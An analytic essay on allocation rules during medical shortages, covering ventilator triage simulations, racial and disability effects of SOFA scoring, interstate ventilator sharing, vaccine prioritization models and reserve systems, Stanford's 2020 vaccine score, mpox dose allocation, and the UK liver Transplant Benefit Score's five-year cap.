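Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, applied the guideline to patients whose outcomes they already knew. They used records from a New York City hospital system that had 263 ventilators before the pandemic. Their simulated crisis began on the day in spring 2020 when the system's patients needed more than 250 ventilators, and it lasted 15 days. All 674 patients in the simulation had received a ventilator in reality, and the researchers assumed that anyone who lost one under the guideline would have died. They ran the simulation 10,000 times because the results depended heavily on lotteries.

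On average, 164 patients, or about one in four, would have lost a ventilator or never received one. In reality, 44.4 percent of them survived, compared with 34.8 percent of the patients who would have received the reallocated ventilators. The difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.06), but a rule meant to save the most lives should have moved ventilators to patients with a clearly higher survival rate.

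Nearly all the losses happened at reassessment. The guideline moved about 154 ventilators from one group of patients to another. Of the patients who lost a ventilator, 71 had survived, compared with 53 of those who received one. On that simple count, which ignores how long each patient would have needed the ventilator, leaving the ventilators where they were would have saved about 18 more people.

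The problem seems to be that the guideline treats slow recovery as a sign of approaching death. Almost half of the patients who lost a ventilator had been on one for at least a week and had either a middling score or a low score that had stopped improving. About 61 percent of them survived. Once classified as blue, they entered the same lottery as patients with several failing organs. When the researchers divided the blue group into three by current score, the survival rate among patients who lost a ventilator fell from 44.4 to 25.3 percent. The revised rule denied ventilators to 188 patients instead of 164, but only about 47 of them had survived, compared with 73 under the original rule.

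Researchers usually count a missing test result as normal, which also affected these findings. Walsh and colleagues expect that hospitals in a crisis would often lack results too. Of the patients who started in red, 31 percent were missing at least three of the six parts of the score, and only 20 percent of those patients survived, about the same as in the blue group. Someone who arrived too sick for a full set of tests could therefore outrank a healthier patient with complete results.

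Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care*, compared several rules using 3,707 admissions to a hospital system in Rochester, New York. With one ventilator for every two patients, New York's bands saved about 13 more lives per thousand patients than a lottery. Giving priority to the youngest saved 29 more than a lottery, and eight times as many life-years as New York's bands. In general, rules that saved more lives also saved more life-years, because younger patients were more likely to survive and had longer left to live. A hospital may still have to choose between the two goals in individual cases like Ann and Bill's. The simulation left out reassessment, and the legality of ranking patients by age is uncertain.

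*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) reached a less favorable result for age. Adding age to a simple SOFA rule led to more simulated deaths. Extra information should not make a perfectly calculated rule worse, so the most likely explanation is that a more detailed rule is harder to estimate from limited data. In the study's simulations with 180 ventilators, a simple rule that excluded patients who scored 11 or more at first, or 10 or more at reassessment, led to an average of 574.1 deaths. The best SOFA-based policy, which was too complicated to interpret, led to 568.5. The simple rule therefore led to about 1 percent more deaths, but it could be explained to a family in one sentence.

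Simulations like these cannot show what would have happened to treated patients without a ventilator. Most assume that those patients would have died. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for comparing eight strategies and also tests the assumption that 10 or 30 percent of the survivors would have lived without one. Some patients in the hospital records died after their families and doctors decided to stop treatment. If doctors gave up sooner on patients with high scores, the score will look more accurate than it is. The records also leave out people whom doctors never put on a ventilator.

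### How often two guidelines agreed

If triage guidelines identify roughly the right patients, two guidelines that both aim to deny ventilators to those least likely to benefit should mostly pick the same people. Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, using 40,439 intensive-care admissions from 2014 and 2015 of patients who had received a ventilator. They compared New York's guideline with one by the doctors Douglas White and Bernard Lo, which adds points for serious long-term illnesses to points based on the SOFA score.

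New York's guideline put 3,612 admissions in its lowest category, and White and Lo's put 1,738 in its lowest. Only 655 were in both, or 14 percent of those that either guideline ranked lowest. White and Lo's guideline put 1,434 of the admissions in New York's lowest category in its highest. Of the patients New York's guideline ranked lowest, 39 percent survived to leave the hospital, compared with 56 percent of those White and Lo's ranked lowest.

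Some disagreement makes sense, because New York's guideline is based only on whether a patient will survive the current illness, while White and Lo's also accounts for the years after it. But a hospital's testing schedule could also determine who lost a ventilator. When the researchers used each patient's worst results from the first day instead of the earliest ones, 60 percent of the SOFA scores changed, and the share of admissions in New York's lowest category rose from 8.9 to 11.3 percent.

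### Whether the score was accurate for Black patients

Miller and colleagues checked whether the same SOFA score indicates the same risk of death for Black and white patients, using 111,885 intensive-care admissions from the same database. The two groups had similar scores overall, but Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with the same score. In the top band of the Pennsylvania system, 2.7 percent of Black patients and 3.8 percent of white patients died. One reason may be creatinine, a substance in the blood used to score kidney function. Black patients have higher levels on average than white patients whose kidneys work equally well.

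The researchers had to raise the cutoffs for Black patients by two points to equalize the risks. By that measure, the Pennsylvania system would wrongly have kept Black patients out of the top band in 15.6 percent of their admissions, and New York's system, which has a wider top band, would have done so in 9 percent. In a severe shortage, patients kept out of the top band could be denied a ventilator.

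In *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, Roy, Showstark and colleagues (2021) studied 2,554 COVID-19 patients in the Yale-New Haven hospital system. On the first day, 19 percent of Black patients had a SOFA score of 6 or more, compared with 13 percent of white patients. Yet 11 percent of Black patients died, compared with 15 percent of white patients. The white patients were much older, with a median age of 75 compared with 62, and the researchers found no significant difference in deaths after adjusting for age, SOFA score and other factors. They concluded that using SOFA could deny care to Black patients whose outcomes were no worse.

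In Rochester, by contrast, white patients had slightly higher scores, and every rule except the lottery gave Black and Hispanic patients a larger share of the ventilators. Walsh and colleagues found no sign that New York's guideline widened racial disparities, but they did not know the race of about a third of their patients.

The studies probably disagree partly because they looked at different patients. Most of Miller's patients never needed a ventilator, and Roy's sample included everyone in the hospital with COVID-19. The Rochester and New York City studies looked only at patients on ventilators, who are the people a ventilator rule would have to choose among. The evidence does not settle whether using SOFA would have led to more deaths among Black patients in 2020, but it does give states good reason to check a score's accuracy in each group before using it. Even an accurate score would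 not account for some communities having more people who need intensive care, which is why Miller and colleagues mention reserving part of the supply for disadvantaged areas.

### Disability complaints

Disability-rights groups began filing complaints about state plans with the civil rights office of the federal health department in March 2020, before these studies came out. In April, Alabama withdrew its 2010 plan, which had listed profound intellectual disability among the grounds for denying someone a ventilator. Pennsylvania revised its plan the same month and removed criteria that automatically lowered a person's priority because of particular disabilities. White and Lo also revised their guideline in April, after critics argued that the original violated antidiscrimination law.

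Piscitello and colleagues point out that an exclusion list can exclude someone who is more likely to survive than a patient who remains eligible. Supporters can still argue that such lists are objective and that anyone can read them. Scores can also penalize disability, though less visibly. The nervous-system part of SOFA depends partly on how well a patient speaks and moves, so someone with cerebral palsy may get a worse score because of a condition unrelated to the current illness.

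People who use a ventilator every day also worried that theirs might be given to someone else. *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation* considers whether desperate hospitals could ask long-term care homes for their ventilators, perhaps even those that residents were using. It argues that homes should be free to keep their spares, since a resident's own ventilator might break. Tennessee and Utah revised their plans that summer, advising hospitals not to reallocate ventilators that patients had brought with them and to adjust the scoring where a disability would distort it.

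The changes made the plans harder to test. Wunsch and colleagues used White and Lo's original guideline because the revised one was hard to apply to individual patients. Judging each patient individually protects people from being rejected because of a diagnosis, but it also makes a decision harder for a family to check.

### Plans that hospitals rarely used

Most of what researchers know about these rules comes from simulations because hospitals hardly ever rationed ventilators this way. Walsh and colleagues cite one case in New York City in spring 2020. Yale-New Haven wrote a protocol and specified who would serve on its triage teams, but never activated it. Arizona in 2020 and Idaho in 2021 did activate crisis standards, but these cover many emergency measures, so activation does not mean anyone lost a ventilator.

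Even if nobody activates a triage plan, doctors who have read it may hesitate to put a low-priority patient on a ventilator. Such decisions would leave little trace in the records.

### Sharing ventilators among states

Hospitals need to ration ventilators less if they can borrow them. COVID-19 peaked at different times in different states, so one state could have idle ventilators while another ran out. Instead of sharing, states were bidding against one another for new machines. *A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing* (Mehrotra, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020) reports that New York ordered 17,000 ventilators at $25,000 each and expected only 2,500 to arrive within two weeks.

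Their optimizer decides how many ventilators each state gets from the federal stockpile and how many it sends back for other states to use. It minimizes the expected shortage of ventilators for COVID-19 patients, summed over all states and days. A missing ventilator counts the same everywhere, as an unfed household does under equal penalties, so one state could bear most of the shortage.

Three settings limit how many ventilators a state can lend: the share it keeps for patients with other illnesses, the share of the remainder it is willing to lend, and a safety stock, which the researchers set at 1.5 times the state's current COVID-19 need. Suppose a state has 1,000 ventilators for COVID-19 patients, needs 100 of them today and is willing to lend a quarter. It must keep 750 plus a safety stock of 150, so it can lend at most 100, even though 900 are idle.

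How much lending helped depended heavily on how many ventilators patients without COVID-19 needed. If states kept 60 percent of their ventilators for those patients, high COVID-19 demand left a shortage of about 2,000 ventilator-days without lending, and only 32 if states were willing to lend half of the rest. If they kept 75 percent, the same willingness to lend reduced the shortage only from about 28,500 ventilator-days to 24,800, because few states had much to spare. In one case, the shortage appeared to grow slightly when states were willing to lend more. The researchers had stopped the solver after an hour and reported the best plan it had found. With the best possible plan, more willingness to lend could not increase the shortage, since no state has to lend.

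Bertsimas, Boussioux and colleagues (2020), in *From predictions to prescriptions*, minimized both ventilator shortages and transfers between states, which are politically as well as practically difficult. Using forecasts from mid-April, they found that states could eliminate the shortages with no state sharing more than 10 percent of its ventilators at a time. The largest transfers went from Ohio, Pennsylvania and North Carolina to New York and New Jersey.

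Dan Adelman, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school, estimated that with average demand, almost 27,000 people would die for lack of a ventilator if the federal stockpile stayed in storage, according to Chicago Booth's *States Could Save Lives by Sharing Ventilators with Each Other*. Distributing the stockpile once would save about 9,000 of them, and moving those ventilators again as needs changed would save about 5,000 more. Chicago Booth reports that 7,070 to 28,197 lives would be saved if the government made the best use of every ventilator in the country, which could take more than 18,000 moves between states.

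A state might still refuse to lend. Suppose it has 100 idle ventilators and a one-in-five chance of needing all of them before they come back, while 100 patients in another state need them today. An optimizer that counts every patient equally will lend them, because 100 patients benefit now and the expected loss is 20 patients. A governor who answers only to the state's residents will count only the expected loss. A federal promise of replacements could change that calculation if the governor believed it.

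Adelman dealt with this reluctance by assuming that no state would lend until its own cases had peaked. That makes the plan more realistic, but it also treats a political choice as a constraint, which leaves patients in states that peak early with fewer ventilators to borrow. Mehrotra and colleagues varied the willingness to lend, so officials could see how much larger the shortage would be if states kept more ventilators for themselves.

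Oregon and California did send ventilators to other states, and the American Hospital Association helped launch an online inventory for moving them to places in need, as AHA's *Study* (2020) reports. A federal program for sharing among hospital systems began with about 4,000 of the roughly 62,000 ventilators that hospitals owned. Bertsimas and colleagues' approach also helped Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut move ventilators among its own hospitals, where it was responsible for patients at both the sending and receiving hospitals.

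The estimated benefits of sharing depend on forecasts that may have been too high. Adelman and Mehrotra's team both used projections from the same University of Washington institute, so their agreement that sharing would help is not independent evidence of how much it would help. Adelman's model predicted about 18,000 deaths nationwide from a lack of ventilators, even after the government had distributed the stockpile once. But the one case of rationing in New York City, the center of the first wave, suggests that the real shortage was far smaller.

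## Who came first when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce?

Unlike a ventilator, a vaccine can protect people other than the one who receives it. Health officials could try to prevent COVID-19 deaths among older people by vaccinating them directly or by vaccinating the younger adults most likely to infect them. The better choice depended on how fast the virus was spreading and what officials wanted to reduce.

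### How the goal changed the order of ages

*Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus* (Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues, 2021) compared five vaccination plans. Four prioritized an age group (under 20, 20 to 49, 20 and over, or 60 and over), and the fifth ignored age. The main simulations used pre-pandemic American contact patterns. They assumed that the vaccine fully protected 90 percent of recipients, that protected people could not pass on the virus, and that 0.2 percent of the population could be vaccinated each day.

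The researchers varied the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people an infected person infects when nobody is immune. The table shows which group came first at two values of R0.

| Goal | Faster spread (R0 = 1.5) | Slower spread (R0 = 1.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | 60 and over | 20 to 49 |
| Fewest life-years lost | 60 and over | 20 to 49 |
| Fewest infections | 20 to 49 | 20 to 49 |

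When the virus spread slowly, vaccinating the adults who had the most contacts could nearly stop it, which protected older people better than vaccinating them directly. Somewhere between an R0 of 1.2 and 1.3, the best plan for preventing deaths switched to vaccinating older people first. Counting life-years lost instead of deaths didn't change the best plan in these cases. Older people have fewer years left to lose, but their risk of dying was so much higher that they still came first when the virus spread quickly.

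At an R0 of 1.5, choosing whether to prevent deaths or infections also meant choosing whether to vaccinate a 65-year-old or a 30-year-old first. At an R0 of 1.15, this choice mattered less because the plans that favored adults led to similar numbers of deaths once there was enough vaccine for a quarter of the population.

Officials also had to choose before they knew some of the facts. In December 2020 the California Department of Public Health's *Guidelines to Californias Health Departments Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine During Phase 1A* (2020) noted that the evidence was too limited to determine whether the vaccine would stop people from spreading the virus. Bubar and colleagues found that if it blocked no more than half of transmission, vaccinating people over 60 first would prevent the most deaths even when the virus spread slowly. Officials who wanted to prevent deaths therefore had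 good reason to start with older people. The best way to prevent infections was less clear, because it depended on how easily children caught the virus. If they caught it as easily as adults, vaccinating people under 20 would prevent more infections than vaccinating those aged 20 to 49.

### Weights in newer models

A modeler who wants to minimize infections gives every infection the same weight, while one who wants to minimize deaths weights each infection by the chance that it will kill a person of the infected person's age. *When is vaccine prioritization worth optimizing?* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined how these weights affect the best plan when there is enough vaccine for 30 percent of the population.

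With realistic weights for COVID-19 and a week's delay before the vaccine takes effect, the plan that minimizes deaths changes abruptly at an R0 of about 1.717. It divides the doses between older people and people with many contacts below that threshold, and concentrates them on older people above it. The threshold is well above the one Bubar and colleagues found, probably because the two models assume different supplies and rollouts.

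Near the threshold, both plans lead to almost the same number of deaths. The difference between an R0 of 1.70 and 1.74 is smaller than epidemiologists can usually measure in an outbreak, yet it determines who gets the doses. An official who saw the results for both plans, not just the optimal one, would know that they could choose on other grounds, such as which plan is easier to run, with almost no additional deaths.

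Feng and colleagues also measure how much of the vaccine's benefit is lost by pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose 1,000 people would die without a vaccine, 600 under the plan that minimizes deaths, and 700 under the plan that minimizes infections. The second plan saves 300 lives instead of 400, a loss of 25 percent. In the model, minimizing deaths at lower values of R0 could allow many more infections while saving few additional lives. At higher values, minimizing infections could lead to many more deaths while preventing few additional infections.

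Other models let officials enter the weights themselves. Ohemeng and Afful (2026), in *Network-Based Multi-Layer Model Using Machine Learning for Optimal Vaccine Prioritization*, provide three "policy weights", for controlling infection, saving money and fairness. They measure fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient of the doses. But each person gets either one dose or none, so if *k* people out of *N* get one, the Gini coefficient is (*N* − *k*)/*N* and the fairness score is

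1 − (*N* − *k*)/*N* = *k*/*N*.

The fairness score is the share of people vaccinated. If 50 of 1,005 people get a dose, the score is about 5 percent whether they are the poorest 50 or the richest 50, so if the number of doses is fixed, the fairness weight cannot change who gets them. The published formula also minimizes the weighted sum, although a higher fairness score is supposed to be better. Taken literally, the formula would favor vaccinating fewer people when fairness has a larger weight.

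A simple way to catch such problems is to raise a weight and see whether the outcome moves in the right direction. *Optimizing vaccine site locations while considering travel inconvenience and public health outcomes* checks whether a larger weight on its health goal prevents more infections.

Even a weight that has its intended effect can change the plan abruptly. In *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling* (2025), Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues modeled Melbourne with enough vaccine for everyone. Their objective combined total illness with two measures of equality between people under 70 and people 70 or older, one for illness from the virus and one for vaccine side effects. When the weight on equal side effects rose past about 0.1, the best plan went from vaccinating everyone under 70 to vaccinating only about 30 percent of them. The expected harm from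 side effects was three times as high in the younger group, so vaccinating about a third of them equalized that harm between the groups, but it also increased total illness.

### From COVAX to the neighborhood

Before officials could rank people by age, someone had to divide the doses among countries. COVAX, a vaccine-buying program led by the World Health Organization (WHO) and two partners, planned to supply countries in proportion to their populations until each had enough for 20 percent of its people. This rule, set by the WHO's allocation framework, gave a country with a severe outbreak no more doses per person than a country with hardly any cases. Wealthy countries had already bought most of the early supply, so COVAX could divide only the doses it managed to obtain.

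Several bioethicists argued in 2020 for sending doses first to the places where each dose would prevent the most premature deaths. Suppose two countries have equal populations and one million doses to share. Every 500 doses prevent a death in the first country, where the virus is spreading fast, while preventing a death in the second takes 5,000. An equal split prevents 1,100 deaths, while sending every dose to the first country prevents 2,000.

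Supporters of equal shares could reply that outbreaks move faster than vaccine shipments, and that a country should not lose doses because it controlled the virus well. Equal shares are also easier for governments to agree on in advance.

Need is also hard to define. Consider two countries of 10 million people, each with enough vaccine for 20 percent. If 5 percent of the first country's population is over 60, it can vaccinate all 500,000 of them and 1.5 million younger people. If 25 percent of the second country's population is over 60, 500,000 of them will go without. Measuring need by age would move doses to the second country, but countries with older populations tend to be richer. Supporters of need-based shares therefore have to decide whether to count deaths, life-years or something broader, such as poverty.

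The United States divided its doses in a similar way. The federal health department gave each state a share based on its adult population, so states with many children got fewer doses per resident, and states with many people over 75 got no extra doses for them. When a fourth wave hit some states much harder than others in 2021, the department kept to population shares, an approach the health secretary called "fair". *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* (Parker, Persad and Peek, 2022) criticizes the department for this.

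Defenders of dividing vaccine among states by population argued that doses sent to a state after a surge began would arrive too late. Parker and colleagues object that no rigorous study supported this. But the worry was reasonable, since the two Pfizer doses were given three weeks apart. The lack of a study also doesn't show how many lives a different split would have saved.

A federal advisory committee then recommended that states first vaccinate health workers and residents of long-term care homes. Its definition of health workers covered about 21 million people, including laboratory scientists who never met patients. People aged 75 and over and frontline essential workers came next.

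The age cutoff was easy to check, and about half of the Americans who had died of COVID-19 were 75 or older. But according to Parker and colleagues, 10 percent of white Americans had reached that age, compared with less than 5 percent of people in minority groups. Most states lowered the cutoff to 65, which still reached some groups better than others. In California, people 65 and over accounted for 88 percent of COVID-19 deaths among white residents and about 62 percent among Latino residents, according to UCSF's *Place-Based Vaccine Distribution* (2021). (These figures leave out health workers and nursing home residents.)

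California still had reason to consider age. In a model of the state described by the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research, vaccinating five million people by age prevented 62 percent of deaths, more than any other rule based on a single factor. An age rule can save the most lives overall and still leave out a larger share of the Latino residents who were going to die.

States could correct for this by adding a disadvantage index, which combines measures such as income, education and housing into one score for each place. The index let them direct doses to badly hit communities without using race itself, which might have been illegal. The National Academies, which advise the federal government, recommended that states set aside 10 percent of their doses for vulnerable areas, using an index from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The federal advisory committee did not include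 this in its recommendations. Parker and colleagues report that two-thirds of states considered some kind of geographical targeting but often failed to carry it out well.

California used its own measure, the Healthy Places Index. In March 2021 the state set aside 40 percent of its doses for ZIP codes in the lowest quarter of the index, leaving 60 percent for the rest. Scoring whole ZIP codes could exclude poor neighborhoods. If a ZIP code contains 30,000 well-off people and 10,000 poor people, its average score may be too high to qualify, even though the poor neighborhood would have qualified if scored separately.

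The ACLU of Southern California compared the state's ZIP code list with one based on census tracts, which are smaller. Latino people made up 53 percent of residents in the disadvantaged tracts that the ZIP codes could miss, compared with about 38 percent of the state's population. Outsiders could work out whom the ZIP codes left out because California had been open about using them.

Many local health departments had no rule for choosing among the millions of people who became eligible on the same day. They gave appointments to whoever booked first, which favored people with fast internet connections and free time. Parker and colleagues argue that departments should have enrolled people automatically and drawn names by lottery.

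### Why the order of filling reserved doses matters

A reserve system sets aside some doses for a particular group and leaves the rest open to everyone. The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez developed the theory for medical rationing in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (2024). Sönmez recounts in *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) that the team persuaded officials and medical ethicists to adopt reserve systems for vaccines and treatments during the pandemic.

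Suppose a clinic has four doses and six patients, ranked by medical risk, and reserves two of the doses for people from a disadvantaged area. It can first give the reserved doses to the two highest-ranked people from that area, then give the two open doses to the highest-ranked patients who remain. It can also give out the open doses first and the reserved doses second.

| Rank | From the disadvantaged area? | Reserved doses filled first | Open doses filled first |
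|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Reserved dose | Open dose |
| 2 | No | Open dose | Open dose |
| 3 | Yes | Reserved dose | Reserved dose |
| 4 | No | Open dose | No dose |
| 5 | Yes | No dose | Reserved dose |
| 6 | No | No dose | No dose |

If the clinic fills the reserved doses first, they go to two patients who would have qualified without a reserve, and the top four patients get vaccinated. If the clinic fills the open doses first, the top-ranked patient gets one of those, which leaves a reserved dose for the patient ranked fifth, and the patient ranked fourth gets none.

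The order in which a state fills reserved and open doses can have a large effect on who gets vaccinated. Suppose 4,000 people enter a lottery for 1,000 doses, a quarter of them live in disadvantaged areas, and the state reserves 10 percent of the doses for those areas. If it fills the reserved doses first, people from those areas will get about 250 doses, the same as in a lottery with no reserve. If it fills the open doses first, they will get about 225 of the 900 open doses and all 100 reserved ones, for a total of about 325. To reach 325 while filling the reserved doses first, the state would have to reserve 32.5 percent of the doses.

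With one ranking and one reserved group, filling the reserved doses last never gives that group fewer doses than filling them first, and often gives it more. If the reserved doses go first, an official could announce a 10 percent reserve and keep the promise exactly, yet give the group no extra doses. The order may depend on how a programmer wrote a loop, and few people would think to ask about it.

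Each part of a reserve system can also rank people differently. A hospital could rank staff by age for some of its doses and by exposure to infected patients for the rest, instead of combining age and exposure in a single score, as Stanford's hospital did.

### Stanford's first 5,000 doses

On December 16, 2020, Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* (2020) announced that its hospitals would soon receive 4,875 doses of the Pfizer vaccine. Stanford promised to focus first on staff who cared for patients in "higher acuity settings", where the sickest people are treated. Two days later, more than a hundred residents and fellows, doctors still in training, protested outside the hospital. According to an open letter from the chief residents, only seven of the roughly 1,300 residents and fellows were included in the first wave of about 5,000 doses. Some senior doctors who had been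 working from home were on the list.

Stanford gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, with higher scores coming first, according to a slide it confirmed as genuine (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, 2020). The score included state guidelines, age, with extra points for the oldest and youngest employees, and three variables based on a person's job. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) lists these variables as how common COVID-19 was in the job and department, the percentage of positive tests there, and the job's share of all tests at Stanford. People wrote these rules by hand, without machine learning.

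Mary Leonard, who chaired the pediatrics department, confirmed that age was a major reason for the result, writing that the score favored employees over 65 and under 25. Most residents are in their late twenties or thirties, so they would have missed both bonuses. She added that most residents and fellows fell within the first 10,000 doses, but leaders "did not recognize that essentially none would fall in the first wave". Anyone who checked the ranking only at 10,000 doses could have found it reasonable and missed a problem that would have been clear at 5,000.

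A chief resident gave a second explanation in an email to colleagues, described in Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*, a reprint of a ProPublica article. The chief resident wrote that the calculation needed a work location and that residents had none because they rotate among units. This is plausible, since all three job variables depended on a person's role and two also depended on the department, but Stanford did not publicly confirm it. When The Stanford Daily asked about the algorithm for *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020), a spokesperson declined to confirm the details.

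Age alone could have produced much the same result. Suppose a score gives up to one point for age and up to one for exposure. A 29-year-old resident on a COVID-19 ward gets 0 for age and 0.9 for exposure. A 68-year-old doctor who sees patients by video from home gets 1 for age and 0.3 for exposure, because other people in the department are catching the virus. The doctor ranks higher, with 1.3 points to the resident's 0.9, even though the resident's location is recorded correctly. If the location were missing, the resident's total would be 0.

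California's guidelines avoided this problem by ranking the criteria instead of adding them. If a facility did not have enough vaccine for all its workers, it was to rank them first by exposure at work and only then by age. Under this rule the resident goes first, however old the other doctor is. The guidelines also based health workers' priority on their exposure at work, "not outside of work". Leonard wrote that Stanford's score, however, favored people from badly hit communities and those most at risk of catching the virus outside the hospital. Stanford had promised in its media kit that the plan "strictly adheres" to state and federal directives.

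Stanford had reason to count age, because an older employee who caught the virus was much more likely to die, and Ross and Brodwin (2020) suggest in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* that the score aimed mainly to prevent deaths. But age is a good guide to who will die only among people with similar chances of infection, and employees on a COVID-19 ward were far more likely to be infected than those working from home. Stanford's chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, defended the variables as similar to those used at other hospitals, but acknowledged that different weights would put different people first.

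It is unclear whether leaders knew about the problem in time to fix it. The chief residents wrote that, as they understood it, leaders had identified the error on Tuesday, December 15, and decided not to revise the plan before Friday. Sehgal declined to say whether leaders had known of an error in the algorithm before the lists came out. He said that Stanford had meant the first lists for review, that people had taken them as final, and that corrections began on Thursday morning. Stanford's leaders apologized, writing that they "should have acted more swiftly to address the errors", according to NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents*. The apology is consistent with the residents' account but doesn't confirm when leaders learned of the error.

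On the day of the protest, the hospital gave out doses first come, first served until they ran out, and one resident waited 90 minutes, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. Stanford then dropped the algorithm and asked departments to list the people at highest risk. The new plan divided workplaces into three exposure levels, and faculty on the original list agreed to wait for frontline residents. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received a dose. Stanford also set up a committee to oversee the plan and a public dashboard to track it.

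The hospital at the University of California, San Francisco, had prioritized staff by their exposure to the virus. It put everyone who worked in COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including janitors, in the same group and assigned at least some of the first appointments by lottery. Nurses and residents made up just over half of the first 896 people it vaccinated. "COVID-19 units first, then a lottery" is also a formula, so the hospital's success doesn't show that hospitals should avoid formulas. This one was simple enough that residents could have noticed if it left them out.

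### Mpox vaccine in 2024

A later shortage, of mpox vaccine, suggests that some practices changed. In November 2024 the World Health Organization and its partners divided about 899,000 doses among nine African countries. They gave 85 percent to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had reported about four in five of Africa's confirmed cases that year. A split by population, like the one COVAX had planned, would have given the country about a fifth.

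Need-based shares were easier to agree on for mpox because it was concentrated in one country, while COVID-19 threatened all of them. The difference between the diseases may therefore explain the change as much as any lesson from COVAX does. Counting confirmed cases can also miss many sick people in districts without a laboratory. If officials in the Congo had used the same count to divide the doses among districts, those with the least testing would have appeared to need the least vaccine.

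## What have organ allocation scores hidden?

Organ allocation provides better evidence about allocation rules than ventilators or vaccines do. Hospitals hardly ever used their ventilator plans, and COVID-19 vaccine was scarce for only part of the pandemic. The shortage of organs is permanent, so a score can rank patients for years, and national registries record who joined the waiting list, who received an organ and who died. But nobody can observe how long a transplant recipient would have lived without the transplant.

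### How the UK liver score measures benefit

Until March 2018, the UK offered livers to transplant centers by region, and each center chose among its own patients according to need. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the country's transplant services, then introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme, which ranks most adult patients nationally by their Transplant Benefit Score. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to predict how long the patient would live with the liver and how long without a transplant. The score is the difference between the two, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

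The score counts only the next five years, although younger patients usually have more years to gain. If a liver would suit both Maya, who is 30, and Tom, who is 62, the score does not count any years that either would gain after the first five.

| Expected years of life | Maya, 30 | Tom, 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with the transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Next five years, without it | 2.5 | 1 |
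| **Benefit within five years** | **2** | **3.5** |
| Whole life, with the transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Whole life, without it | 3 | 1 |
| **Benefit over a whole life** | **27** | **11** |

The transplant would add 27 years to Maya's life and 11 to Tom's. Tom gets the offer because the score counts only 2 of Maya's years and 3.5 of his.

The score's designers wanted to know how much longer a transplant would let each patient live. They had data for only five years, so they used five-year benefit as the target variable, the measurable quantity that a score predicts in place of what its designers care about.

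The cap also makes the score much more like the rule it replaced. About 85 percent of recipients survive for five years, so most groups of patients get credit for roughly 4.5 years with a transplant. A figure that is nearly the same for everyone barely affects the ranking, so the highest score goes to whoever would die soonest without a liver. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, since predicting survival after the transplant was supposed to be the new score's main advantage.

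A longer cap might not be enough to help Maya. With a ten-year cap, she might get credit for 8.5 years with the transplant and 3 without it, a gain of 5.5 years. Tom might get credit for 8 years with it and 1 without, a gain of 7, so he would still come first. Predictions also become less reliable over longer periods, so designers who wanted to count whole lives would have to accept more guesswork.

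### What the score did to younger patients

A patient group pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It told officials that the cap would underestimate how much younger patients would gain, and that a younger patient's death meant "a greater number of expected years of life lost". It also argued that a long wait is especially harmful to young adults, who may be trying to start a career or a family. The cap stayed in place, and according to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers still did not mention its effect on younger patients when they discussed the score's limitations in 2024.

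Few patients knew about any of this. In November 2023 the Financial Times reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, had discovered by accident that a score would determine whether she got a liver. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She worked out how it affected people her age from a web app built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. The app let her enter her own results and see what happened without knowing how the formula worked.

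In 2024 researchers measured the effect of age by combining synthetic data with the records of 1,808 patients at Scotland's liver transplant unit. Patients aged 60 and over were about as sick as those aged 25 to 49 by the standard measures, but their median score was 1,317 days, compared with 706 for the younger group. The model predicted that both groups would live about the same number of days over the next five years with a transplant, 1,599 for the older patients and 1,573 for the younger. Without one, it predicted 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were sick enough to join the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill to reach such a score.

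These figures illustrate two different complaints about the score. One is about the choice of what to count, because the cap makes young and old patients look alike after a transplant. The other is that the gap between 263 and 861 days is a prediction that may be wrong. If doctors used to find livers quickly for young patients who got worse, the young patients left in the waiting-list records would mostly be the stable ones, and a model trained on those records would predict that young people can safely wait.

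If the prediction is right, the scheme has a good defense. Without a transplant, Tom will probably die within about a year, while Maya can wait some time for another liver. After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger patients to older ones and death rates evened out across ages, which suggests that the old system had exposed older patients to more risk. Someone who cares most about preventing deaths on the waiting list could see the table and still choose Tom. But officials had described the score as measuring the benefit of a transplant, and few people would guess from that description that a 62-year-old would usually outrank an equally sick 30-year-old.

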